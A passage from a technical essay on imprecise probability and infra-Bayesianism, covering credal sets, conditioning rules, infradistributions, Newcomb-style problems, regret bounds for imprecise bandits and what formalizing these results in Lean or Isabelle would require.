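A short calculation makes the conflict even clearer. Write t ⊕ u for an unknown choice between t and u, and t + u for a fair coin flip between them. Suppose that the order of the options doesn't matter, that a choice between two copies of the same thing is just that thing, and that the two kinds of choice can trade places. Then

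t ⊕ u = (t ⊕ u) + (t ⊕ u) = (t ⊕ u) + (u ⊕ t) = (t + u) ⊕ (u + t) = (t + u) ⊕ (t + u) = t + u.

An unknown choice would then be the same as a fair coin flip, leaving no imprecise probability. Any workable theory has to give up one of these assumptions. In the usual approach with convex sets, you can't always swap the order of a random choice and an unknown one without changing the result.

### Naming the unknown choices

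Liell-Cock and Staton instead give each unknown choice a name. Two uses of the same name refer to the same draw, and different names refer to different draws. A program with names is a function that takes an answer for each name and returns one probability distribution. The shared-draw program has one name and two possible answers, while the separate-draws program has two names and four combinations of answers. We recover the credal set by taking all mixtures of the function's values.

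This blocks both derivations. When we move the shared draw into the branches, both copies keep its name and so remain the same draw. In the calculation, swapping the options of an unknown choice means swapping the meanings of "true" and "false" for its name, and we can't do this for only one copy.

The method satisfies both rules. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that composing programs with names never gives a larger credal set than composing their convex sets, and can give a smaller one. They also show that treating any more programs as equal would mean giving up one of the rules or the connection to credal sets. The drawback is extra bookkeeping, because two programs with the same credal set can still count as different.

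The theory covers only finite sets of outcomes and credal sets with finitely many corners, and it has no loops. *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2025) gives axioms for a variant of the theory in a graphical notation, which can also represent conditioning.

This approach seems to suit Mathlib well. A function from answers and inputs to probability distributions is a Markov kernel, and Degenne reports that Mathlib contains the results needed to show that kernels form a Markov category, although nobody had defined the category there. Someone would still have to keep track of the names. In Lean, A × (B × C) and (A × B) × C are different types, which already makes composing kernels awkward, and lists of names would probably cause the same problem.

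### A theory of approximations

*A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) starts from domain theory, which describes computation as a series of better and better approximations. Events can be only partly known, so the paper represents an event as a pair of disjoint open sets, U and V, where U contains outcomes that definitely belong to the event and V contains outcomes that definitely don't. The event's probability under a single distribution σ is the interval from σ(U) to 1 − σ(V). For a credal set, the interval runs from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end across the distributions in the set. The paper proves that the map from a credal set and an event to this interval is continuous in the sense of domain theory, so better approximations of the credal set and the event give better approximations of the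 interval.

Their conditional probability agrees with the generalized Bayes rule for events that are fully known, so red again gets the interval from 1/3 to 1 in the urn. They also give rules for deriving rational bounds on conditional probabilities and prove that these bounds can get arbitrarily close to the ends of the interval. Such rules might work well in a proof assistant, although a library would need the underlying domain theory first. Their extension to two spaces starts from a joint distribution, so they don't have to choose a joint set.

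One of the paper's examples contains a numerical error. It uses four beta distributions, a standard family on the interval from 0 to 1, and reports a lower bound of 0.371 on a conditional probability. Two of the four, Beta(2,5) and Beta(5,2), are mirror images, so they must give the range from 0.4 to 0.6 the same probability. The paper lists 0.525 and 0.498, but the correct value is about 0.19 for both. Correcting both lowers the bound to about 0.217. The theorems don't depend on this example, but the paper recommends the lower bound as a cautious estimate for safety-critical applications, and 0.371 is too high to be cautious.

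### How much do the disagreements explain?

It seems that the basic theory is settled and that a library could include it now. The envelope theorem, Schmeidler's theorem and Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem involve neither conditioning nor joint sets. Gong and Meng's three conditioning rules give different answers for the urn even though they start from the same credal set.

Some basic definitions still differ. Edalat and colleagues, for example, allow credal sets that are not convex. But developers can postpone such choices by starting a library with lower previsions.

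Libraries can also include several versions of a concept. Mathlib has separate definitions of independence, conditional independence and independence relative to a kernel. Degenne proves the lemmas once for the kernel version and derives the lemmas for the other two from it. A library could define all three conditioning rules in the same way and prove how they are related. An easy first result would be Gong and Meng's theorem that Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule both turn a 2-monotone capacity into another one, since the proof only divides an inequality by a constant.

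The disagreements matter more for a theory of learning, because an agent that learns from observations needs an update rule. Infra-Bayesianism has its own rule, so formalizing the generalized Bayes rule would not be enough to check infra-Bayesian results.

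## What does infra-Bayesianism add, and what would checking its foundations require?

Infra-Bayesianism adds a constant payoff to each distribution in a credal set, which lets an agent update on an observation and still follow the plan it made beforehand. It also describes environments that react to the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would have done in situations that never came up. Lean and Isabelle probably already have most of what is needed to prove the main duality theorem. Deciding which definitions to formalize is harder, because Kosoy and Appel have changed their minds about some of them.

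### Learning a property of the world

The usual guarantees for a Bayesian learner apply to realizable problems, in which one of its hypotheses describes the environment exactly. The learner then eventually acts as if it had known that hypothesis from the start. Diffractor (Appel's forum name) and Vanessa Kosoy argue in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that an agent in the real world can't meet this condition, because exactly describing a world that contains the agent takes more computation than the agent can do. Learning theory has classical results about nonrealizable prediction, but few about nonrealizable reinforcement learning, where the agent's actions affect what happens next.

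In infra-Bayesianism, the agent learns properties of the environment. For example, an endless sequence of bits may be too complicated to predict, but perhaps every other bit is 0. The matching hypothesis is the credal set of all distributions under which every other bit is certain to be 0. This set doesn't constrain the remaining bits. The agent ranks its policies by the maxmin rule, which scores each policy by its lowest expected utility over the set, as if an adversary called Murphy picked the distribution. If the environment has the property, the agent's expected utility is at least the score of the policy it chooses.

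Everything so far falls within imprecise probability, although Kosoy and Appel came up with sets of distributions independently and found the literature afterwards. They consider the update rule and the link to environments their main innovations.

### Why updating needs a constant

Diffractor and Vanessa explain the update rule with two environments. The agent doesn't know which one it is in. In both, it sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 after tails, whatever it says. After heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

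After tails, it should say "tails", which helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. Given this, its expected payoff depends on what it plans to say after heads:

| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best plan is therefore to say "tails" every time. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent conditions each environment separately. Saying "heads" yields 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" yields 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

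The tie arises because the agent has forgotten what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. That branch contributed 0.5 to the expected payoff in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If we add these amounts back, we recover the values in the table, and "tails" is the better choice. An agent is called dynamically consistent if its later choices agree with its earlier plan. To be dynamically consistent, the agent must store, for each environment, a measure over what can still happen and a number for the payoff from branches that can no longer happen.

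### Sa-measures and infradistributions

Let X be a compact metric space, such as a finite set or the space of infinite bit sequences. Gambles in this theory are continuous functions from X to the interval [0, 1].

An a-measure is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure on X and b ≥ 0 is a constant. It gives a gamble f the value m(f) + b, where m(f) is the integral of f. The total mass of m need not be 1. An sa-measure also allows m to be a signed measure, with negative mass in some places, as long as b is at least as large as the total negative mass. Since f never exceeds 1, the negative part lowers the value by at most b, so the value of a gamble is never negative.

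The value of f under a set H of sa-measures is the infimum of m(f) + b over all (m, b) in H. The set is an infradistribution if it meets these conditions:

- H is non-empty, closed and convex.
- H is upper complete, which means that adding any sa-measure to a member gives another member.
- The minimal members are a-measures. (A member is minimal if it isn't the sum of another member and a non-zero sa-measure.)
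- The value of f is uniformly continuous in f.
- The constant gamble 0 has value 0, and the constant gamble 1 has value 1.

Many sets give the same values, and upper completeness makes H the largest of them. Adding an sa-measure to a member of H never lowers that member's value, so including the result in H doesn't change the infimum. A credal set is closed and convex for a similar reason.

The duality theorem describes the same objects without sets. A functional h on gambles gives the values of an infradistribution if and only if it is uniformly continuous and monotone, has h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, and is concave:

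h(pf + (1 − p)g) ≥ p·h(f) + (1 − p)·h(g) for 0 ≤ p ≤ 1.

H can be recovered from h as the set of all sa-measures (m, b) such that m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every gamble f, so each h comes from only one infradistribution. An infradistribution is an ordinary probability distribution when h is linear. It is a credal set when scaling a gamble or adding a constant to it does the same to its value, and Kosoy and Appel call such infradistributions "crisp".

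Infradistributions keep only the first of the three axioms for lower previsions, that a gamble is worth at least its worst payoff. For a constant c, concavity gives h(c) ≥ c·h(1) + (1 − c)·h(0) = c, and monotonicity extends this bound to other gambles. The scaling axiom no longer holds, and superadditivity fails in general because concavity implies it only in combination with scaling.

The product of infradistributions depends on their order. To evaluate a gamble on two quantities, one applies the second functional for each value of the first quantity, then applies the first functional to the results. In effect, Murphy chooses the second distribution after seeing the first outcome. For the two coins, each with a probability of heads between 1/3 and 1/2, a bet that they match is therefore worth 5/12, as in the adversary's version earlier.

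### Conditioning the urn on "not yellow"

To update on an event, the agent must specify a gamble g that says what it would have received if the event had not happened. Let L be the function that is 1 on the event and 0 outside it. For a gamble f, write f★g for Lf + (1 − L)g, which pays f on the event and g elsewhere. The updated functional is

(h | L, g)(f) = [h(f★g) − h(0★g)] / [h(1★g) − h(0★g)].

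The subtraction and division ensure that the constant gambles 0 and 1 again have values 0 and 1. For a single probability distribution, g cancels out and the update is ordinary conditioning.

For Ellsberg's urn, h(f) is the minimum of f(red)/3 + b·f(black) + (2/3 − b)·f(yellow) over b from 0 to 2/3. We learn that the ball is not yellow, and g pays a constant c on yellow. Then

h(f★g) = f(red)/3 + 2/3 × (the smaller of f(black) and c).

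This is 0 for f = 0 and (1 + 2c)/3 for f = 1, so the updated value of f is

[f(red) + 2 × (the smaller of f(black) and c)] / (1 + 2c).

If c = 0, this is f(red), so the agent is certain that the ball is red. If c = 1, it is f(red)/3 + 2f(black)/3, so red has probability 1/3 and black 2/3.

The two answers differ because Murphy chose the urn before the draw. If yellow pays nothing, the worst urn has only red and yellow balls, so a ball that isn't yellow must be red. If yellow pays the maximum, the worst urn has no yellow balls. For bets on events, c = 0 always reproduces the Geometric rule and c = 1 reproduces Dempster's rule if the agent starts from a credal set. Neither rule gives the interval from 1/3 to 1 that the generalized Bayes rule gives for red.

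With c = 1/2, the updated value is f(red)/2 plus the smaller of f(black) and 1/2. A bet that pays 1 on black is worth 1/2, but so is a bet that pays only 1/2 on black, which violates the scaling axiom. Superadditivity fails too, because two of the smaller bets add up to the larger one and their values add up to 1, but the larger bet is worth only 1/2, so no credal set has these values. A comment on *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a later post in Kosoy and Appel's sequence, states that updating a credal set usually produces an infradistribution that isn't a credal set.

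After the update with c = 1/2, the constant in each a-measure is the urn's share of the payoff from yellow. At one end of the original credal set, the urn without black balls becomes an a-measure with mass 1/2 on red and a constant of 1/2. At the other end, the urn without yellow balls becomes one with mass 1/2 on red, mass 1 on black and a constant of 0. This second a-measure has total mass 3/2, so it isn't a probability distribution.

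The denominator can be 0, for example when we condition the urn on "black" with g = 0. The worst urn has no black balls, so the agent gets no payoff whatever it does. With g = 1, the same update works and makes black certain. As with the generalized Bayes rule, a definition in Lean has to exclude the 0/0 case explicitly.

The denominator also serves as the event's probability when an agent has a prior over several infradistributions. Kosoy and Appel prove a version of Bayes' theorem in which the agent updates each hypothesis separately and multiplies its weight by its denominator. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to Ellsberg's urn and to an urn known to hold 30 balls of each colour. After "not yellow", the denominators with g = 0 are 1/3 for Ellsberg's urn and 2/3 for the known urn, so the weight of Ellsberg's urn falls from 1/2 to 1/3. With g = 1, the denominators are 1 and 2/3, and its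 weight rises to 3/5. The same observation can count for or against a hypothesis, depending on what the agent stood to gain if the ball had been yellow.

The gamble f★g has to be continuous, so L must be continuous as well. L is continuous for any event in a finite space, such as the urn's, and for the event that a history begins in a certain way, but not for an event such as "the length is below 1.5 metres". Kosoy and Appel therefore also allow L to take values between 0 and 1, so that L gives the probability of the observation at each point.

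### Policies and predictors

A policy specifies the agent's action after every possible history of actions and observations. An infra-Bayesian belief function assigns each policy an infradistribution over the histories that could result, up to some details of normalization.

Diffractor and Vanessa prefer a belief function to a set of environments because different sets can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose an agent presses button 0 or button 1 and then sees a 0 or a 1. In one environment it sees the number it pressed, and in the other it sees the opposite number. Whichever button it presses, it could see either number. Adding a third environment that always shows 0 doesn't change any policy's worst case or the infra-Bayesian belief function.

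Infra-Bayesian belief functions can also describe environments that depend on the agent's policy. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts 100 dollars in a glass box if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the box full, would take only that box. A second box always holds 1 dollar. An ordinary environment can depend only on actions the agent has already taken, but here the contents of the glass box depend on what the agent would do next. An infra-Bayesian belief function can map each policy to its outcome, such as 100 dollars for taking only the glass box when it is full and 1 dollar for always taking both.

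Kosoy and Appel also use what they call the Nirvana trick to reduce such problems to ordinary environments. For every policy, they add an environment in which the predictor expects exactly that policy. If the agent ever does something else, it receives an infinite reward, called Nirvana. Murphy avoids this by choosing an environment whose prediction is correct.

The trick works only if the agent's actions can show that a prediction was wrong. Suppose the agent would take one box on seeing it full and both on seeing it empty, and Murphy picks the environment in which the predictor expects the agent always to take both. If the predictor never errs in carrying out its rule, the box is empty, the agent takes both boxes as predicted, and it gets 1 dollar. The agent never sees a full box, so it never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong by taking only one. Its policy therefore guarantees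 no more than always taking both.

If the predictor fills or empties the box wrongly 1% of the time, a mispredicted agent sometimes finds it full, takes only that box and reaches Nirvana. Murphy now has to predict correctly, so the agent is guaranteed 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1 = 99.01 dollars. Always taking both boxes guarantees 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 101 = 2 dollars. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* calls a problem "pseudocausal" if a mispredicted agent has some chance of entering the situation about which the prediction was wrong.

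The post lists nine conditions that an infra-Bayesian belief function must meet to count as a hypothesis. Six resemble the conditions on an infradistribution, and the rest mostly concern how the sets for different policies fit together. The last condition requires that changing a policy only in the distant future has little effect now. It allows a predictor that fills a box if it expects the agent to take one box for the next 100 rounds, but not a predictor that fills the box only if it expects the agent to do so forever. Kosoy and Appel need this condition to prove that an optimal policy exists.

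They later found that Nirvana follows from the definitions. An impossible situation corresponds to an empty set of a-measures, and the infimum of an empty set is infinity. With real numbers, Mathlib's default of 0 for this infimum would make an impossible situation the worst outcome instead of the best, and the agent would avoid proving predictions wrong. Using the extended real numbers, which include infinity, solves this problem.

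Kosoy has also extended the theory to agents that are part of the physical world, to address the problem of naturalized induction. Filan (2022) interviews her about this work in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. A reinforcement learner's hypotheses usually concern its own observations, so to use a physical theory it also needs a bridge rule specifying where in the world those observations arise. Infra-Bayesian physicalism instead starts from hypotheses about the physical world and which computations the world runs. The basic objects were first defined on finite sets, so a library could state those definitions without measure theory.

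### What the duality theorem rests on

Much of the proof resembles that of the lower envelope theorem. Since h is concave, the region below its graph is convex. Given a gamble f and a small ε > 0, the point at height h(f) + ε above f lies outside this region, so the Hahn–Banach theorem gives a hyperplane separating the two. This hyperplane is the graph of a function m(·) + b that is never below h and comes within ε of it at f. For a coherent lower prevision we can choose a hyperplane through the origin, but here it may cross the vertical axis at any height b.

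We need the ε because h may be infinitely steep at the edge. If X has a single point, for example, a gamble is a number t between 0 and 1, and h(t) = √t meets all the conditions. No straight line touches this graph at t = 0 and stays above it. Steeper and steeper lines above the graph come arbitrarily close to it at t = 0, so h(0) is an infimum that no member of H attains. Kosoy and Appel often exclude such cases by requiring the minimal members to have bounded mass.

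The Riesz representation theorem identifies the linear part m with a signed measure. The version in most textbooks covers positive functionals, so a library may have to derive the signed version. To show that each h has only one infradistribution, we also need a separation theorem in the space of signed measures, and the fact that every continuous linear functional on that space comes from a continuous function on X.

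In the table, "believed present" has the same meaning as before.

| Ingredient | Use | Lean (Mathlib) | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn–Banach | Separating hyperplanes | Believed present | Believed present |
| Riesz representation | Turning functionals into measures | Believed present | Proved |
| Jordan decomposition | The negative part of a signed measure | Believed present | Believed present |
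| Zorn's lemma | Existence of minimal members | Believed present | Believed present |
| Banach–Alaoglu | Attained minima when the mass is bounded | Believed present | Special case proved |
| Hausdorff metric on compact sets | Continuity in the policy; topology on infradistributions | Believed present | Not checked |
| Convex conjugates | Kosoy and Appel's way of writing H | Not checked | Not checked |

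The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the greatest distance one might have to travel from a point in either set to reach the other. The topology that a metric on infradistributions produces does not depend on the choice of metric on measures. Vanessa and Diffractor prove results of this kind in a follow-up post, *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory*.

A library could postpone most of this by starting with functionals, as with lower previsions. In Lean, the definition might look roughly like this:

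```lean
def unitGambles (X : Type*) [TopologicalSpace X] : Set C(X, ℝ) :=
  {f | ∀ x, f x ∈ Set.Icc (0 : ℝ) 1}

structure Infradistribution (X : Type*)
    [TopologicalSpace X] [CompactSpace X] where
  toFun : C(X, ℝ) → ℝ
  concave : ConcaveOn ℝ (unitGambles X) toFun
  mono : MonotoneOn toFun (unitGambles X)
  unif : UniformContinuousOn toFun (unitGambles X)
  zero : toFun 0 = 0
  one : toFun 1 = 1
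```

This version is flawed because the function also has values outside the gambles, where no condition applies. Two objects could therefore agree on every gamble and still count as different, which would make the duality theorem false as a one-to-one correspondence. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by setting h to −∞ outside the gambles. In Lean, one could do the same with extended real numbers or define h only on gambles. With either definition, the update formula and the theorem about priors would not need measures.

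### Definitions that keep changing

Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction now opens with a warning that its notation is obsolete. It recommends Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead, which uses credal sets for most of the basic theory. Only the fifth part of Gelb's work, on Newcomb's problem and similar problems, needs more general objects, called supracontributions. A library that follows Gelb could therefore cover much of the theory with definitions that imprecise probability already needs.

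The definition of upper completion has been particularly unstable. Appel recalls that he and Kosoy switched opinions about three times on whether to add all sa-measures to H or only a-measures. The difference shows up with the distribution that puts all its mass on a point x, which gives a gamble f the value f(x). Adding the sa-measure with mass −1 at x and constant 1 produces a guaranteed payoff of 1. This can't lower the value if payoffs never exceed 1, but it does if f(x) = 3. Adding all sa-measures therefore suits gambles with payoffs between 0 and 1, while adding only a-measures suits gambles whose payoffs have no upper limit.

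The choice also affects normalization, since 1 is no longer a natural value to scale to if payoffs have no upper limit. Someone who formalized one version would have to revise both the duality theorem and its proof to get the other. Proofs that use only concavity and monotonicity would probably still work.

Infra-Bayesian logic has a more serious problem. Kosoy proposed it as a language for writing hypotheses, so that an agent could give shorter descriptions more weight, as AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent, does with computer programs. In this logic, a statement about a point of X corresponds to a closed, convex set of measures on X. Each measure in the set has a total mass of at most 1, and the set also contains every measure smaller than one of its members. "And" means the intersection of two sets, and "or" means the convex hull of their union.

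A model of the logic has to interpret each operation as a continuous map, but intersection isn't continuous. On the interval from 0 to 1, the statements "the point is 1/2 − 1/n" and "the point is 1/2 + 1/n" contradict each other for every n ≥ 2, so their intersection contains only the zero measure, which stands for "false". But as n grows, both statements approach "the point is 1/2", and the intersection of that statement with itself is not false.

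Researchers at SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment research, looked for a different category of spaces and maps in which the logic would work. The pullback along a function s turns a statement about s(x) into a statement about x. Part of the difficulty is that pulling back along two functions in turn must give the same result as pulling back along their composition.

| Candidate | Problem |
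|---|---|
| Compact Polish spaces with continuous maps | Intersection and some pullbacks are discontinuous |
| The same spaces with discontinuous maps allowed | Pullbacks don't compose |
| Ordered spaces with monotone, upper semicontinuous maps | The same problem with pullbacks remains |
| Compact metric spaces with larger sets of measures and maps that never increase distances | Intersection is continuous but can increase distances |
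| The same metric spaces with maps that at most double distances | Pullbacks don't compose |

In an example for the fourth candidate, two pairs of statements are at distance 1/2, but their intersections are at distance 2/3. Allowing maps to stretch distances by some fixed factor above 1 doesn't help, because applying two such maps in a row can stretch distances by the square of that factor. The researchers found no candidate that worked, and they didn't know whether the obstacle was technical or a sign of a deeper problem.

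If X is finite, intersection is continuous. Suppose two sequences of sets converge, and both limits contain a measure μ. Then the sets far enough along each sequence contain measures close to μ. Taking the smaller of the two masses at each point of X gives a measure that is still close to μ and belongs to both sets, because the sets contain every measure smaller than a member. On the interval, this construction fails because one measure has its mass at 1/2 − 1/n and the other at 1/2 + 1/n, so the smaller mass is 0 everywhere.

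A first-order version of the logic on finite sets therefore works, and it covers the researchers' examples of decision processes with finitely many states. It can't express statements about other statements, because there are infinitely many sets of measures on X even when X has only two points.

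## Which learning guarantees would need checking, and what do they rest on?

The main learning guarantees in this field are bounds on regret, which measures how much an agent loses by having to find out which hypothesis is true. Kosoy and Appel proved these bounds for several kinds of problem, and in most of them regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The proofs use probability over histories, concentration inequalities, minimax arguments and convex geometry. Someone could probably check most of the results in Lean today for finitely many actions, observations and hypotheses. Checking the general versions would first require more definitions and a few geometric lemmas.

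### Regret against a worst case

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent chooses one of several arms in each round and sees an outcome that determines its reward. A hypothesis ordinarily gives each arm a probability distribution over outcomes, but in the versions discussed here it gives each arm a credal set. An adversary who knows the whole history picks a distribution from the chosen arm's set, and can pick a different one each round.

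An arm's guarantee is the lowest expected reward over its credal set. An agent that knew the hypothesis could always choose the arm with the highest guarantee. Over N rounds, a learning agent's regret is N times that guarantee, minus its lowest expected total reward across the adversaries the hypothesis allows.

Suppose a safe arm always pays 0.5, and a risky arm pays either 1 or 0. In each round, the risky arm pays 1 with probability at least 0.7 under the optimistic hypothesis and at least 0.3 under the cautious one. The highest guaranteed expected payoff per round is then 0.7 under the optimistic hypothesis and 0.5 under the cautious one. Over 10,000 rounds, always choosing the risky arm has regret 2,000 under the cautious hypothesis, and always choosing the safe arm has the same regret under the optimistic one.

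A simple rule does much better. The agent chooses the risky arm until its wins after t rounds fall more than 200 below 0.7t, then switches to the safe arm for good. Under the cautious hypothesis, regret is at most 201, because the agent has won at least 0.7t − 201 rounds when it switches. Under the optimistic hypothesis, the agent switches only through bad luck, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits the probability of this to e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. Each safe round then adds 0.2 to the regret, so the expected regret is below 1. If the margin of 200 grows in proportion to √(N ln N), regret grows at that rate too.

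The better-known Hoeffding inequality assumes independent rounds, and an adversary who reacts to the past can violate that assumption. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality allows each round to depend on earlier ones.

### Infra-Bayes learnability

In the credal-set version of infra-Bayesianism, the agent chooses a whole policy and tries to keep its loss small. A hypothesis Λ comes from a set of environments. It maps each policy π to the credal set Λ(π) of distributions over infinite histories that these environments produce when the agent follows π. Such a map is a crisp causal law, a special case of an infra-Bayesian belief function. The expected loss of π under Λ, written E_Λ(π)[L], is the largest expected loss over Λ(π), and regret is

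Reg(π, Λ, L) = E_Λ(π)[L] − min over policies π′ of E_Λ(π′)[L].

The loss L depends on a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much the future counts. When γ is close to 1, the agent can spend a long time learning without adding much to its loss. A countable collection of laws is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret under every law in the collection tends to 0 as γ tends to 1.

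Some collections of laws aren't learnable. Suppose a collection has two laws, and the agent starts by pressing one of two buttons. Under one law, pressing the left button first leads to the maximum loss forever, and pressing the right button first leads to no loss. Under the other, the reverse holds. Whichever button the agent presses, its regret stays at the maximum under one of the laws.

An agent can also have a prior over laws and choose the policy with the lowest average expected loss. The main theorem is that these optimal policies learn the collection if it is learnable and the prior gives every law a positive probability. The published proof has a gap, because it starts from a policy that fails to learn and exchanges a limit with an infinite sum. This assumes that the regret under each law has a limit as γ tends to 1, but a policy can fail to learn because its regret keeps oscillating.

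A direct argument avoids this problem. Let π* be the optimal policy for a given γ, let π be the policy from a family that learns, and let ζ(Λ) be the prior probability of Λ. Regret is never negative, so

ζ(Λ) · Reg(π*, Λ) ≤ average regret of π* ≤ average regret of π.

The second inequality holds because average regret and average expected loss differ by a number that doesn't depend on the policy. The average regret of π tends to 0, since each term does and the prior's total weight is 1. Therefore Reg(π*, Λ) also tends to 0. The proof also shows that regret can be larger under laws with a small prior probability, up to 100 times the average for a law with probability 1%.

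One way to justify assigning probabilities to laws, when the true environment is too complex to be a hypothesis, is to start with a prior over exact descriptions that are too complex to use and replace each one with a simpler law that allows it. The prior then represents how much regret the agent will tolerate under each law.

### Checking a continuity proof line by line

Crisp causal laws automatically meet the continuity condition that guarantees an optimal policy exists. The condition is that if two policies agree for a long time, their credal sets are close together. Assume finitely many actions and observations, and let the distance between two infinite histories be 2⁻ᵗ if they first differ at step t. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the expected values they give any function g that takes values from 0 to 1 and whose values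 at two histories never differ by more than the distance between them. A proof in Lean could go as follows.

1. Take policies π₁, π₂, … that converge to π. It is enough to show that Λ(πₙ) converges to Λ(π), because sequences determine continuity in a first-countable space. The policies form such a space since there are only countably many finite histories. *Library fact:* a countable product of first-countable spaces is first-countable.
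2. Fix a number of steps T. From some n onwards, πₙ and π choose the same action after every history shorter than T. *Library facts:* convergence in a product means convergence in each coordinate, and a convergent sequence in a finite discrete space is eventually constant.
3. Sort the infinite histories into finitely many groups by their first T steps. Every environment gives each group the same probability under πₙ as under π. *Library fact:* the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which constructs a distribution over infinite histories from the probabilities of single steps, with the correct distribution for the first T steps.
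4. Within a group, g varies by at most 2⁻ᵀ, so its expected values under πₙ and π differ by at most 2⁻ᵀ. *Library facts:* an integral is the sum of the integrals over a finite partition, and larger functions have larger integrals.
5. The bound is the same for every g and every environment. Each distribution in either credal set therefore has a counterpart in the other within 2⁻ᵀ, so the Hausdorff distance between the sets is at most 2⁻ᵀ. *Library fact:* the Hausdorff distance is at most r if every point of either set has a point of the other within r.

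For example, if the policies agree for 10 steps, the credal sets are within 1/1024 of each other. The same bound holds if the definition of Λ(π) also includes mixtures and limits.

The published proof has the same structure, but a proof assistant would reject two of its lines. The first bounds the difference within a group before establishing that the group has the same probability under both policies, and the bound can fail if the probabilities differ. For example, if g lies between 1/2 and 1 on a group with probability 1/2 under one policy and 1 under the other, the published expression is 1 × 1/2 − 1/2 × 1 = 0, but the true difference can be as large as 3/4. The second derives the convergence of the credal sets from the convergence of each environment's distribution. This doesn't follow with infinitely many environments, since some distributions may converge much more slowly than others.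 Step 5 needs the uniform bound, which the earlier steps supply.

The published definition of a policy also needs care. It defines a policy only on histories that the policy can produce, but describes the set of policies as a subset of a product space. A reader pointed out that this set should be a quotient, in which two functions count as the same policy if they agree on all the histories they can produce. In Lean, it would be easier to define policies as functions on all finite histories and accept that some different functions behave identically.

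### Bandits with linear hypotheses

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) proves regret bounds for bandits whose hypotheses restrict the expected outcome by linear equations. One example has three outcomes, numbered 0, 1 and 2, so the distributions over them form a triangle. An arm's credal set is the part of a line through the triangle's centre that lies inside the triangle. The agent chooses an angle x, and the line's angle is x + θ, where θ is unknown. The reward is 1 for outcome 2 and 0 otherwise.

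The best arm makes the line parallel to the side between outcomes 0 and 1. Outcome 2 then has probability 1/3 everywhere on the line, so the arm guarantees 1/3. If the line instead passes through the corner for outcome 2, its other end lies on the opposite side, where outcome 2 has probability 0. Choosing such an arm for 900 rounds can earn 300 less than the best arm guarantees.

The agent can learn θ by averaging the outcomes for one arm, because the average must end up close to the line. The adversary can hide the line's direction by always choosing the centre, but the agent then earns an average of 1/3 anyway. The adversary can therefore cause regret only by revealing information about the line's direction.

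Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, uses this fact. It keeps a set of hypotheses that are still plausible, picks the one with the highest guarantee, and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome rules out a large part of the set. Then it picks again. If the agent earns less than the guarantee, the average outcome must have moved away from the outcomes the chosen hypothesis allows.

The general theorem makes four assumptions:

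- A credal set depends only on the expected outcome.
- The allowed expected outcomes are the solutions of linear equations within a compact convex set.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and changes no faster than the outcome does, in a suitable norm.
- The equations are also linear in the hypothesis, which is a vector from a compact set. For every arm and hypothesis, they have a solution among the possible outcomes and none of them is redundant.

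Regret over N rounds is then

Õ(R S⁻¹ D_Z² D_W^(5/6) √N + D_Z² C),

where Õ hides logarithmic factors. D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, D_W is the number of independent equations, and C is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. R measures the size of the hypotheses in a particular norm. S measures the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the outcome set. If the angle is small, a point can be close to both but far from their intersection, so the average outcome tells the agent less.

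When there are finitely many outcomes, a second bound replaces D_W^(5/6) with the square root of D_W times a logarithm of the number of outcomes. A third bound grows only with ln N. It requires a gap g > 0, meaning that if one hypothesis's best arm would be a mistake under a less optimistic hypothesis, the two hypotheses must predict clearly different outcomes for that arm.

Kosoy also proves lower bounds, which show that R, S and D_Z must all appear in some form. One of them shows why the theorem excludes inequalities, such as "the probability of winning is at least 0.7". In this construction, the hypotheses become inequalities as S tends to 0, and regret grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). The exponent rises from 1/3 at D = 4 to 0.8 at D = 11 and approaches 1 as D grows, so no single exponent below 1 works for every dimension. The example with the safe and risky arms falls outside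 the theorem for this reason, even though a simple rule solves it.

The main geometric step in the proof is a lemma about slicing a convex body. Suppose a linear function on a convex body in D dimensions has a maximum absolute value of 1, and we keep only the slice where its absolute value is at most 1/(D + 1). The slice contains at most 1 − 1/e² of the volume, about 86%, and at most 3/4 in two dimensions. Each time IUCB changes arms, it keeps at most this fraction of its set of hypotheses. The lemma would be a good place to start formalizing, since its proof only compares two cones, one an enlarged copy of the other.

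The proof also uses two deeper theorems, but a formalization could avoid both. It uses John's ellipsoid theorem to show that a convex body whose narrowest width is w contains a ball of radius w/(2D). A classical result gives a ball at least as large, of radius w/(D + 1), because it shows that the body's centre of mass is at least that far from every supporting hyperplane. The exponent 5/6 comes from a theorem of Giannopoulos that compares arbitrary norms with the sum of absolute values. A much easier comparison gives D_W instead of D_W^(5/6).

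### From estimates to decisions

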